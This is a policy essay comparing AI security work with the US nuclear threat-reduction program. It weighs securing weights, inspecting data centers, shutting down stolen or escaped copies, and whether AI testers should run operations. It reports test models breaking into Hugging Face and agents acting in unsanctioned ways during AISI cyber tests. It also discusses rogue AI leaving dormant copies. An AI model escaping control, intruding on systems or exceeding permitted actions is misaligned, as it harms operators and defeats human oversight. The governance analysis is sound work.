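|---|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights and data centers | Guarding Russian warhead stores | The weights, and the machines and buildings that hold them | AI developers and cloud companies |
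| Inspecting large computing sites | Treaty inspections of missile bases | AI chips and records of their use | Mostly companies, sometimes governments |
| Shutting down stolen or unauthorized copies | Destroying missiles and silos | Each copy and the computer that runs it | The developer owns the model, but usually not the computer |
| Helping infrastructure operators during an AI-driven attack | Technical reachback and the mobile Ebola laboratories | The victim's network | A hospital, power company or other operator |
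| Offering safe work to specialists | The science centers for former weapons scientists | Dangerous knowledge | In practice, the people who have it |

### Securing weights and data centers

CTR also helped Russia protect warheads it intended to keep. GAO reported in 2003 that this help included transport, an inventory system and the guard force. Warhead security is a better guide to AI fieldwork than missile destruction, because AI companies also intend to keep their models.

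A developer has good reasons to accept help. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to build, and a thief could strip out its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but it found that security varied widely. Some developers had committed to protecting their weights from criminal gangs and insiders, while others had made no public commitment. AI data centers might be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

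AI companies have money, unlike Russia in the 1990s, but they lack some of the information that governments have. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses a scale of five security levels developed at RAND, an American research organization. It says companies may need help from their country's intelligence and security agencies to reach the levels near the top, where the attacker is another state. A government team could, for example, warn companies about particular hackers or help check staff.

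Companies can protect model weights with ordinary measures, such as limiting who handles them, encrypting them and watching for large data transfers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes building the protection into hardware, which would give attackers fewer ways in. It describes defending weights against top-tier adversaries as one of the hardest problems in AI security.

Guarding a model's weights does not stop others from copying its abilities. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that six companies based in China had copied abilities from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The companies used distillation, which means putting huge numbers of questions to a model and training another model on the answers, and doesn't require access to the weights.

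To check that a model's weights are secure, inspectors could examine the locks, software and access records, then hire hackers to try to steal the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that it may be easy to confirm that a site can prevent the theft of chips, but harder to confirm that it has the much higher level of security that weights need. Even if the site passed every test, someone could have copied the weights before the inspection.

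The result would also go out of date. GAO found that the US Energy Department had completed many of its planned upgrades at dozens of Russian nuclear sites over more than two decades, but that by 2020 little was known about conditions there. AI security would go out of date much faster, because the best models improved so much on AISI's test networks between April and November 2026 that a security check from the spring might be of little use by winter.

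### Inspecting large computing sites

An AI inspector's job would resemble that of DTRA's treaty teams. The inspector would count the chips in a data center, check their identifiers and compare the site's electricity use with what that many chips should need. If the site used much more, it might have undeclared chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes all these checks. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that seven included on-site inspectors.

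The owners would want something in return for accepting inspections. Foreign buyers could get the chips themselves, since the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to more than a dozen countries. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that checks on how buyers use the chips could replace such sweeping bans, which would also let American companies sell more. A government might accept inspections of its own sites to see inside a rival's, as Washington and Moscow did with missiles.

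*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as usable now, though it needs many staff and cannot monitor a site continuously. Cameras could fill part of this gap and cost less than visits, but they are easier to fool. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes live video inspections by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, or by approved auditors. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses cameras in containers designed to reveal tampering, and UN inspectors in Iraq put remote-controlled cameras at missile engine test stands.

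Finding out what the chips are doing is much harder. Inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty had to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from the outside, and they did so by measuring neutrons, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts. Nobody has a comparable instrument for AI. A chip gives off heat whether it is training a dangerous model or forecasting the weather.

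Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways of checking how owners use large groups of chips. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three depend on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. Governments could start on these three fairly soon, but it is unclear how well they would work if the staff were loyal to their employer and good at lying. The technical methods need substantial research first, because a determined cheat could probably get around today's versions.

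Companies would also worry about inspectors learning their secrets. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a study of five international security agreements, reports that the United States rejected one proposed way of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because of concerns about proprietary information. Without formal inspections, the convention failed to detect the Soviet Union's secret program, which defectors eventually exposed.

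Software could reduce this problem by checking the code so that inspectors would not have to read it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes such checks for declared chips, but they could not detect work at a small, secret data center. An inspection can therefore prove how many chips are at a known site and, if the research goes well, what the owner is using them for.

### Shutting down stolen or unauthorized copies

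The target might be a stolen model on a criminal's servers, or an AI agent that has escaped its developer's control and copied itself to other machines. A cloud company that found such a copy on its computers would probably be glad to remove it, but a thief or a hostile government would not agree to that, so a program that depends on the owner's consent would not work against them.

A team would first have to find the computers running the AI. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that hidden marks in a model's output, or software that recognizes AI-written text, might help. Copies that run only in data centers are then fairly simple to shut down, but this may be impossible if they have spread to personal computers. The nearest existing operation is probably the FBI's removal of a spying program from private computers, but that program could not adapt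 to avoid the agents.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates containing a rogue AI from eliminating it. Governments would contain it by cutting off the data centers, networks or power it needs. They would then have to eliminate it before reconnecting anything, because a hostile AI might have left dormant copies on devices in many places. For the worst cases, Gruetzemacher's plan includes shutting down power supplies and accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something even worse. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites a RAND report on other extreme measures, such as setting off electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere or trying to shut down the whole internet. Only heads of government could order these measures.

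In Ukraine, American satellites could confirm that a missile silo was gone. A team that deletes a model can show that it deleted one file, but not that nobody had copied the file first, and a copy would work as well as the original. According to *The Closing Window*, verifying that no further copies existed would be extremely difficult, even if only a small group had received the weights.

In the closest real case, a developer secured its own model. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing, including an unreleased prototype, had reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and cut off researchers' access to it. It could do this because it owned the prototype and knew where it was. The encrypted prototype still exists, much like a deactivated Russian warhead in storage.

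Two days later, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. This requirement would not help with copies that a developer no longer controls.

### Helping operators during an attack

Hugging Face did not need a government rescue team, because its own security staff and AI agents detected and stopped the intrusion. They had begun to reconstruct what happened before OpenAI's team contacted them. But the public did not learn whose models were responsible until five days after Hugging Face announced the attack.

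A hospital or a small water company would have far fewer specialists, and good reason to let a government team in if its systems stopped working. People who had already tested the leading models might recognize one of them from its methods and suggest which connections to cut. This advice would resemble DTRA's reachback service. If the operator also needed staff and equipment, the work would be closer to sending mobile laboratories to West Africa during the Ebola epidemic.

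Governments would also need to know who or what was behind an AI attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found that they needed this information to shape the international response.

Much of the useful work would come before an attack. Gruetzemacher suggests automatic cut-offs, like the rules that halt trading on a stock exchange, for accidents in which AI systems interact too fast for people to step in. Political leaders might be more willing to order a shutdown if they knew that food, medicine and power supplies could survive it. Operators and the government would have to agree in advance on liability and confidentiality, much as CTR's umbrella agreements settled liability before the contractors arrived.

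Afterward, the team could show that services were running, that it had replaced the stolen passwords and that it could find no further sign of the intruder. This would be fairly good evidence that this one network had recovered, but the attacker could still try another.

### Offering safe work to specialists

The Soviet collapse left 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists without full-time work, according to GAO. One of them, Igor Domaradskij, had been a director at a biological weapons laboratory in Obolensk. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* reports that in March 1992 he was so desperate for work that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow. A year later he made a similar offer to the president of a Russian region, and reportedly got no response.

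The International Science and Technology Center gave such people another choice. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set it up in 1992. NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)* describes it as a clearinghouse for civilian projects. By its own count, ISTC has spent more than $1.6 billion on over 4,500 projects involving more than 80,000 experts. It pays grants directly and tax-free, audits the projects and visits the sites.

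The scientists agreed because they needed the money. Russia agreed partly because it benefited from about $1.5 billion of the center's funding by 2015, and its officials helped choose the projects. According to ISTC, Russia now accuses the center of developing biological weapons through projects those officials approved.

It is hard to prove that such a program worked, because a scientist who did not sell secrets might not have sold them without it either. Even the number of weapons scientists involved is uncertain. GAO found that in 97 projects of a similar Energy Department program, more than half of the roughly 6,450 participants claimed no weapons experience. It was also hard to tell when the job was finished. In 1996 the National Academies reported that American funding for the center would probably fall to zero by 2003, as Russia moved to a market economy. The center is still operating,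 with a wider mission.

The center spent an average of about $20,000 per expert over its whole life, which many researchers at leading AI companies earn in a month. A government could offer AI specialists well-paid safety research with plenty of computing power, but it would be competing with rich employers instead of rescuing people from unemployment.

Offering jobs to AI researchers would make more sense if a government closed a dangerous project, or if an international agreement stopped some kinds of research. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include monitoring where AI researchers work. Researchers would probably prefer a job offer to being monitored, and the offer might also make them more willing to report a secret project. The government could show who had accepted a job and what they had published, but not what they had told a former colleague.

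### Where the comparison with weapons fails

The most obvious difference between weights and warheads is that weights can be copied, but ownership matters almost as much. In Ukraine the United States dealt with a government that could order its army to give up the missiles. The most advanced AI models belong mainly to competing private companies. If one company withdrew a model, its customers could move to a rival, and its government might not welcome that either.

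CTR also worked best on things their owners no longer wanted. Once Russia had a use for its rocket fuel, the American disposal plant near Krasnoyarsk had nothing to dispose of. A successful AI model has paying customers from the start, so its owner has even less reason to give it up.

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Encryption is probably the closest of the four to model weights, because it is also information that people can copy. American export restrictions very likely limited the spread of strong encryption, but people who really wanted it still got it. The restrictions also encouraged companies to support deliberately weak versions, and in 2023 researchers were still finding security flaws linked to that practice.

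A warhead is only a weapon, while the same AI model can help a doctor and a hacker. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They repeatedly mention that AI is software, that it develops very quickly and that private companies lead the field. Some add that no event comparable to Hiroshima has persuaded governments to agree on the danger.

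Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because it gives researchers a language for discussing rivalry between states, includes failures to learn from, and makes ambitious proposals easier to take seriously. These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but they are less help to someone planning an operation, who needs to know whether a particular method will work on a particular object.

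### Chips and data centers can be counted

The best reply to these objections is that AI still needs physical machines. Vermeer concludes that nuclear-style controls may suit AI that could do serious and widespread harm, requires large resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. Training a leading model fits this description well.

Governments could start at the chip factories. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, three companies make the special memory that AI chips need, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data center. If that failed, governments could stop production at a handful of sites. The first START treaty similarly stationed inspectors permanently at certain missile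 facilities to check every vehicle large enough to hold a missile.

The chips that already exist are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten used data on about 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which researchers had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Investigators could probably trace many of the others, but about a million might remain unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is. One project had used public sources to find the data centers that held 15% of the chips, although it looked only for the largest data centers.

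Large data centers are much fewer. A 2023 estimate put the number above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, including those not built for AI, though this was probably too low even then. The former Soviet Union had 831 missile silos in about 1994, so inspectors have dealt with similar numbers before.

Smaller sites are the problem. Koopmanschap and Barten measure them in equivalents of the H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia:

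| H100 equivalents | Power | What someone could see from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of this size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning on a 12-meter container |

In one test, a computer program that searched satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. An owner trying to hide a data center could probably hide a larger one, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents. One of the eight proposals they studied would require monitoring any group of 16 or more H100s, which is about 600 times smaller than the sites that satellites can reliably find.

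Building a dangerous model also takes less computing power as methods improve, so inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten considered only what is technically possible. Companies and governments might refuse access long before inspectors reached the technical limits.

Counting chips also does much more to control training than to control copies. Baker and colleagues describe methods for work that uses thousands of chips for several months. Running a finished model takes far less. *The Closing Window* says it is very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on an unmonitored group of chips. Inspectors might therefore stop someone from training a new dangerous model but have no way to find a stolen copy of an existing one.

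### How well the CTR model carries over

CTR worked when the owner wanted help, the team could find the weapon and both sides could confirm the result. Ranked with these conditions in mind, the five operations look like this:

| Rank | Operation | Would the owner want it? | Could the team find its target? | Could it prove the job done? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Securing weights and data centers | Usually, if its secrets stayed safe | Yes | Partly |
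| 2 | Emergency help | Yes | Yes | Mostly, for one network |
| 3 | Inspecting computing sites | Only in exchange for something | Large sites, yes | Yes for chip numbers, not yet for their use |
| 4 | Safe work for specialists | Rarely at present | Usually | No |
| 5 | Shutting down copies | A thief would not | Sometimes | No |

Site security comes first because the company and the government want much the same thing. The company keeps its model, and the government can supply knowledge that the company could not buy. Unlike Russia in 1992, however, rich companies can afford to turn down the offer.

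Emergency help comes second, although it looks even easier in the table, because it helps the victim but leaves the attacker's model untouched, whereas CTR tried to remove the danger before anyone was hurt.

Inspection has the most tangible target and the best-tested methods, but most of those methods come from treaties, and governments have only proposals for AI. Export deals could make AI inspection more like CTR, because a buyer would accept visits in return for chips it wanted.

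A science center for AI would be easy to set up. Few specialists need one now, but that could change quickly if a government banned their work.

Shutting down copies of a model comes last, although it most resembles CTR's best-known work. Rebuilding a missile silo in Ukraine would have taken a long time and been visible by satellite, but anyone with a spare copy of a model can replace a deleted one almost at once. The work would therefore be more like policing than disarmament. Governments may still have to do it, because stopping even one copy could end an attack.

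## Should the body that tests AI also carry out operations?

Securing model weights, helping the victims of an attack and shutting down stolen copies would all need a trained team, and a government would have to decide where to put it. The government could add the team to the body that tests AI models, so that research and operations shared a director, as they do at DTRA. Or it could leave operations to cybersecurity agencies and the police, and have the testers advise them.

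Nobody seems to have cited DTRA as a reason to combine AI testing and operations in one body. Hatz's review of nuclear comparisons mentions neither the agency nor Nunn-Lugar. Vermeer lists the 1991 Nunn-Lugar program among past efforts to control nuclear material. People who want an AI agency that can act have mostly drawn on examples from aviation, nuclear power and disaster planning.

### Who has proposed an operational agency

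*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) describes one of the fullest versions. Ortega works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior. Before releasing a leading model, a company would write a "national security case", which uses test results to argue that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. Any later event that weakened one of its claims would count as an incident. If a company had claimed that its model could not help an amateur attack the power grid, and then found someone using it against a substation, it would have 24 hours to tell the government.

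One agency would receive the report and, if necessary, contain the incident or coordinate others, such as electricity companies restoring a grid. It would use its access to the model to investigate the cause, and could then order all the relevant companies to improve their security. Ortega admits that companies would have a reason to make as few claims as possible, and suggests that the agency could review the cases before release.

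Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, propose a smaller AI Emergency Response Unit. It would forecast dangerous abilities, coordinate departments and alert national security advisers in an emergency, while other agencies would presumably enter the data centers. The paper also recommends regular drills, a hotline with trained staff, and government auditors inside AI companies.

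In its *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025), ControlAI, a group that opposes building superintelligent AI, asks Congress to turn the American testing institute into a "powerful and independent" agency for both security and regulation.

In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, has focused on government powers rather than a new agency. Whittaker writes in *Preparing for AI Emergencies* that the centre concluded in September 2025 that the government could not properly intervene in an AI crisis. TIME reports that the centre wants officials to be able to make companies share information and restrict public access to their models in an emergency.

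In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025, proposes a council that would meet weekly and bring together technical leaders from the AI companies and senior security officials. It would report to one White House official, who could order more tests or convene an emergency response. Existing agencies would still do the work, and she thinks the United States can manage without a new agency or a new law.

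### The case for combining

Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues write in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024) that people who study a threat are usually the best at working out how to counter it. Their example is vaccines, which scientists often develop by working with the dangerous germs. AISI's staff have watched two OpenAI models break into the Zero Energy network, so they should have a good idea of what such an attack looks like. If they also ran a response team, they could turn their records into a detection tool without waiting for another agency to ask for one.

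The time saved might be modest, though, because AISI and the NCSC already worked closely on Zero Energy without a merger.

Staff who have handled real incidents may also design better tests. Nuclear power offers some evidence. After a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started a fire safety research program, which led to new rules in 1980. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, it stationed at least two inspectors at every plant. The NRC investigates accidents, funds research and writes the rules, so it did not have to persuade another agency to study fires, though the new fire rules still took five years.

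AI testers have already had incidents during their own tests. The break-in at Hugging Face in July began inside an OpenAI test. AISI has published a report on AI agents that behaved in unsanctioned ways during one of its routine cyber tests, and in October 2026 it described security changes to its evaluations. Any organization that runs dangerous models needs people who can contain them. This is probably the best argument for giving testers some operational skills, but they do not need power over other people's computers to contain their own experiments.

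The last argument is that preparation saves time. The agents at Hugging Face carried out more than 17,000 actions before the company contained them, and OpenAI took several days to realize that they were its own. On 11 September 2001, according to Ortega, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) closed American airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center. The FAA could act that quickly because it already had the controllers, radio links and authority it needed.

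AI has nothing comparable. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold for when an AI system's escape from human control should trigger an emergency response. Governments therefore have good reason to train a team and agree on its instructions in advance. But that team could work just as well in a cybersecurity agency as in the testing body, as long as it could reach the testers at any hour.

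### Objections and replies

AISI can test unreleased models because companies agree to share them. If it could also shut those models down, company lawyers might advise sharing as little as possible. The EU deals with this by fining companies that refuse, but a company that is forced to share may hand over only what the law requires, while one that trusts the testers might also mention a problem they had not thought to ask about.

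The better reply is that many operations would help the company. A developer whose weights have been stolen, for example, has a reason to call a body that can help find the thief. The objection is therefore much stronger against a tester that can stop models than against one that helps recover from a theft. Some company leaders also seem willing to accept closer contact. According to FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for independent evaluators inside the leading AI companies.

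A more practical objection is that other agencies already do this kind of work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre counted 429 cyber incidents in its 2025 annual review, 204 of them nationally significant, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science office. The FBI removes malicious software from private computers under court warrants. A testing institute would need years to build similar experience.

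Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* argues that arrangements for cyber crises suit neither the threats nor the people involved in an AI crisis. It calls for a plan that brings in AI companies, experts and data center operators. That seems right, but it supports writing a better plan and lending experts to the agencies that already respond to attacks. It does not show that the testers should take over the response.

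Operations could also crowd out research. DTRA's officials put combat support first, and much of its research has followed that priority. An AI body could have a worse problem because few people know how to test the leading models, and those same people would be in demand in an emergency. A separate account for operations, like CTR's, would protect the research money but not the researchers' time, so the body would also need full-time response staff and a limit on how long they could borrow the testers.

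The most serious objection is to the power a combined agency would have, since it could declare a model dangerous, act against it and then judge whether it had been right. Zelikow and colleagues want governments to get much better at assessing AI threats, but they write that evaluators are "not the right people to strike the balance" between a model's risks and its benefits. They would leave that decision to democratic government.

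The best reply is to let someone else make the decision. A judge could approve entry to a data center, and a minister could order a shutdown, just as DTRA's experts need military orders before they can help destroy a bunker. The law could also reserve the strongest powers for extreme cases. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) defines an AI catastrophe as one that could be expected to kill at least dozens of people or cause billions of dollars in damage. These limits would make a combined agency safer, but they would also slow it down, and speed is one of the main reasons for creating it.

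### Accident investigators and regulators

In aviation, accident investigators are separate from the people who make the rules. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and recommends changes, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether to require them. Congress made the NTSB fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1974. The FAA would be a poor choice to investigate a crash alone, because its own rules or inspections may have contributed to it.

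An AI testing body could end up in the same position. If it missed a dangerous ability and the model later caused a disaster, investigators would have to ask why the test had failed, and they should not all come from the body that ran it.

Aviation investigators also stay out of arguments over blame. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) explains that EU law allows information from a major crash investigation to be used only to improve safety, not to punish people or sue a company. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that without separate operators, regulators and investigators, companies tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicize them. It cites a proposal by Chatzipanagiotis to bring independent investigators into the EU's AI rules and to separate reporting from liability. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the EU AI Act currently makes providers investigate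 their own incidents but does not specifically require them to report the results.

Unlike in aviation, a single nuclear agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, both investigates and regulates. But that agency was itself created by separating regulation from promotion, when Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had done both, in 1974.

The aviation precedent does not rule out fieldwork by testers. The NTSB's investigators travel to crash sites at short notice and examine the wreckage, but they cannot write the FAA's rules or punish an airline. An AI testing body could likewise send its testers to the victim of an attack and leave orders and penalties to another body.

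The investigators would need records rather than wreckage. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists logs of what an agent did, documents about the system and access to it, and information about the tools it used. It recommends that governments require companies to keep and share such data. Otherwise a company could delete the logs before investigators arrive.

Britain has so far kept AI testing separate from regulation. techUK (2024), a technology trade association, reports that the AI Security Institute (AISI) does not intend its tests to certify a system as safe and describes itself as a "supplementary layer of oversight". AISI's website says its job is to inform governments "so they can keep the public safe", which leaves the action to others. The government's page for AISI says it also develops and tests ways to reduce the risks.

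That page also lists the institute under the Cabinet Office, although AISI's website still places it in the science department. The Cabinet Office coordinates the British government's response to emergencies, so the move could bring the testers closer to crisis decisions without giving them any new powers. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, both evaluates models and enforces the rules.

### Four designs

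A government could organize testing and operations in at least four ways:

| Design | Who tests | Who acts | Legal basis | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined agency | The agency | The same agency | A new law covering both jobs | Ortega's proposal |
| Testing institute on call | The institute | Police and cybersecurity agencies, with its advice | Mostly existing law | AISI's work with the NCSC |
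| Assistance program | Any testing body | The program's staff and contractors, by invitation | Its own statute and agreements with partners | CTR |
| Regulator | The regulator or outside experts | The company, under orders | A law with penalties | The EU AI Office |

The combined agency would need the fewest steps to get from a test result to an operation, but every objection above would apply to it in full.

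An on-call institute would be the cheapest option to set up, because the police and cybersecurity agencies that would call on it already exist. It would need a standing contract that guaranteed staff time, security clearances and an answer within hours. DTRA's reachback service works in much the same way, and most of its customers are outside the agency.

An assistance program would copy CTR more closely. Its statute would list what it could do, and a separate account would keep emergencies from using up the testing budget. It could sign agreements with friendly governments, cloud companies and infrastructure operators before anything went wrong, but it would have no power over anyone who refused. Chatham House, a British policy institute, recommends such "off-the-shelf" arrangements for AI because officials have little time to negotiate during a crisis.

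A regulator could act against an unwilling company. An earlier Senate bill, which MacKenzie, in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, describes, would have created an office to test leading models for extreme risks before release. The AI Kill Switch Act is closer to a pure shutdown power. It would give that power to the Department of Homeland Security, not to the center that tests models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives the details:

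- Companies would report serious incidents within 15 days.
- The department could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials.
- Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

The bill was still in committee in late November. Ted Lieu, one of its two sponsors, wants Congress to pass it before he joins the House Democratic leadership in January. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) points out that even if the bill passes, the government would still depend on the companies to cooperate, because the companies would switch off the models themselves.

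### An invented case: stolen weights in Leeds

The following case is invented, and the timings are rough estimates. An American company has built, but not released, a model that is very good at hacking. On Thursday morning its security staff discover that someone copied the weights three weeks ago. By Friday morning they have traced one copy to eight servers in Leeds, England, which a shell company rents from a small hosting firm. The thief has removed the safeguards and is using the model to look for a way into European electricity networks. Britain is a close ally, and the hosting firm is willing to help.

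Once the firm knows, it can cut off the customer within minutes. But switching off the servers would erase their working memory, which might show who was using them and where else the weights had gone. It would be better to disconnect the servers from the internet, leave them running and copy the evidence before deleting anything. The evidence would include the weights, so someone would have to store a dangerous model until the trial, somewhere more secure than an ordinary police evidence room.

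| Design | Who learns of it | Who may act in Leeds | Under what law | When the copy goes offline | What remains undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined agency | The agency, by Friday morning, if companies must report within 24 hours | The hosting firm with the agency's help, or British police | The firm's consent or a British warrant | Friday afternoon | Rebuilding trust if the agency also punishes the developer |
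| Institute on call | The FBI, if the developer calls it, then British police and the NCSC | The hosting firm or British police, with the institute's advice | The firm's consent or a British warrant | Friday night, or Monday without a standing contract | Making other developers report thefts |
| Assistance program | The program, when the firm or the British government asks for help | The program's team, by invitation | Its statute, an agreement with Britain and the firm's consent | Friday night by remote help, with a team there on Sunday | Reaching any host that refuses help |
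| Regulator | Possibly nobody, if the law does not cover unreleased models | Nobody from the regulator | Its orders bind only the developer | Not through the regulator's order | Shutting down the copy |

The American combined agency would be a few hours faster than the other designs, mainly because of the 24-hour reporting rule, which Congress could add to any of them. The agency's testers might already know the model and could help confirm that the copy was genuine, even if the thief had altered it. But an American law would give the agency no right to enter a building in Leeds, so it would need the same consent or warrant as everyone else.

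An institute on call could supply the same knowledge if its agreement with the developer let it discuss the model with the police. British police could seek a warrant because breaking into computers is a crime under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Both countries belong to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, whose members have contacts on duty day and night and can ask one another to preserve computer data quickly. Formal requests for evidence can take months, so the police would want to ask for the data to be preserved first.

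Britain would not need much from an assistance program, since it has AISI and the NCSC. The program would be more useful if the servers were in a friendly country with few AI specialists. The agreement would also have to be in place before the theft. In Ukraine, it took ten months to go from the idea of hiring one large contractor to a signed contract, while the thief in Leeds could move the weights to another country in an afternoon.

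The regulator does worst because the developer no longer controls the copy. The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not apply, since it covers systems that companies offer to others and this model is unreleased. Even if the developer had released it, the Act would apply only if the company had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The bill's emergency power concerns a "loss-of-control scenario", which Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, describes as a model taking a risky action that its developer did not intend. A lawyer could argue that this includes actions ordered by a thief, but the department could still instruct only the developer. A regulator with broader powers could at least make the developer fix the weakness that let the thief in.

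If the hosting firm refused to help, British police could still try to get a warrant. A proposed change to the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let officials close data centers if an AI system posed a catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Alex Sobel, an MP who backs the change, told the House of Commons in June that Britain lacks the "capability to pull the plug", according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). Closing a whole data center would cut off every other customer in it, so it would make little sense for eight servers that police could disconnect one by one.

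In all four designs, the thief could still be free and might have other copies. Investigators would need to search the servers' records for those copies, warn the electricity companies and find out how the weights left the developer's network. If another copy turned up in a hostile country, investigators could not rely on a British court warrant or an invitation from a hosting firm. An American president could then order a covert or military operation, as with Iran's nuclear sites, but merging the testers with an operations team would not make that decision easier.
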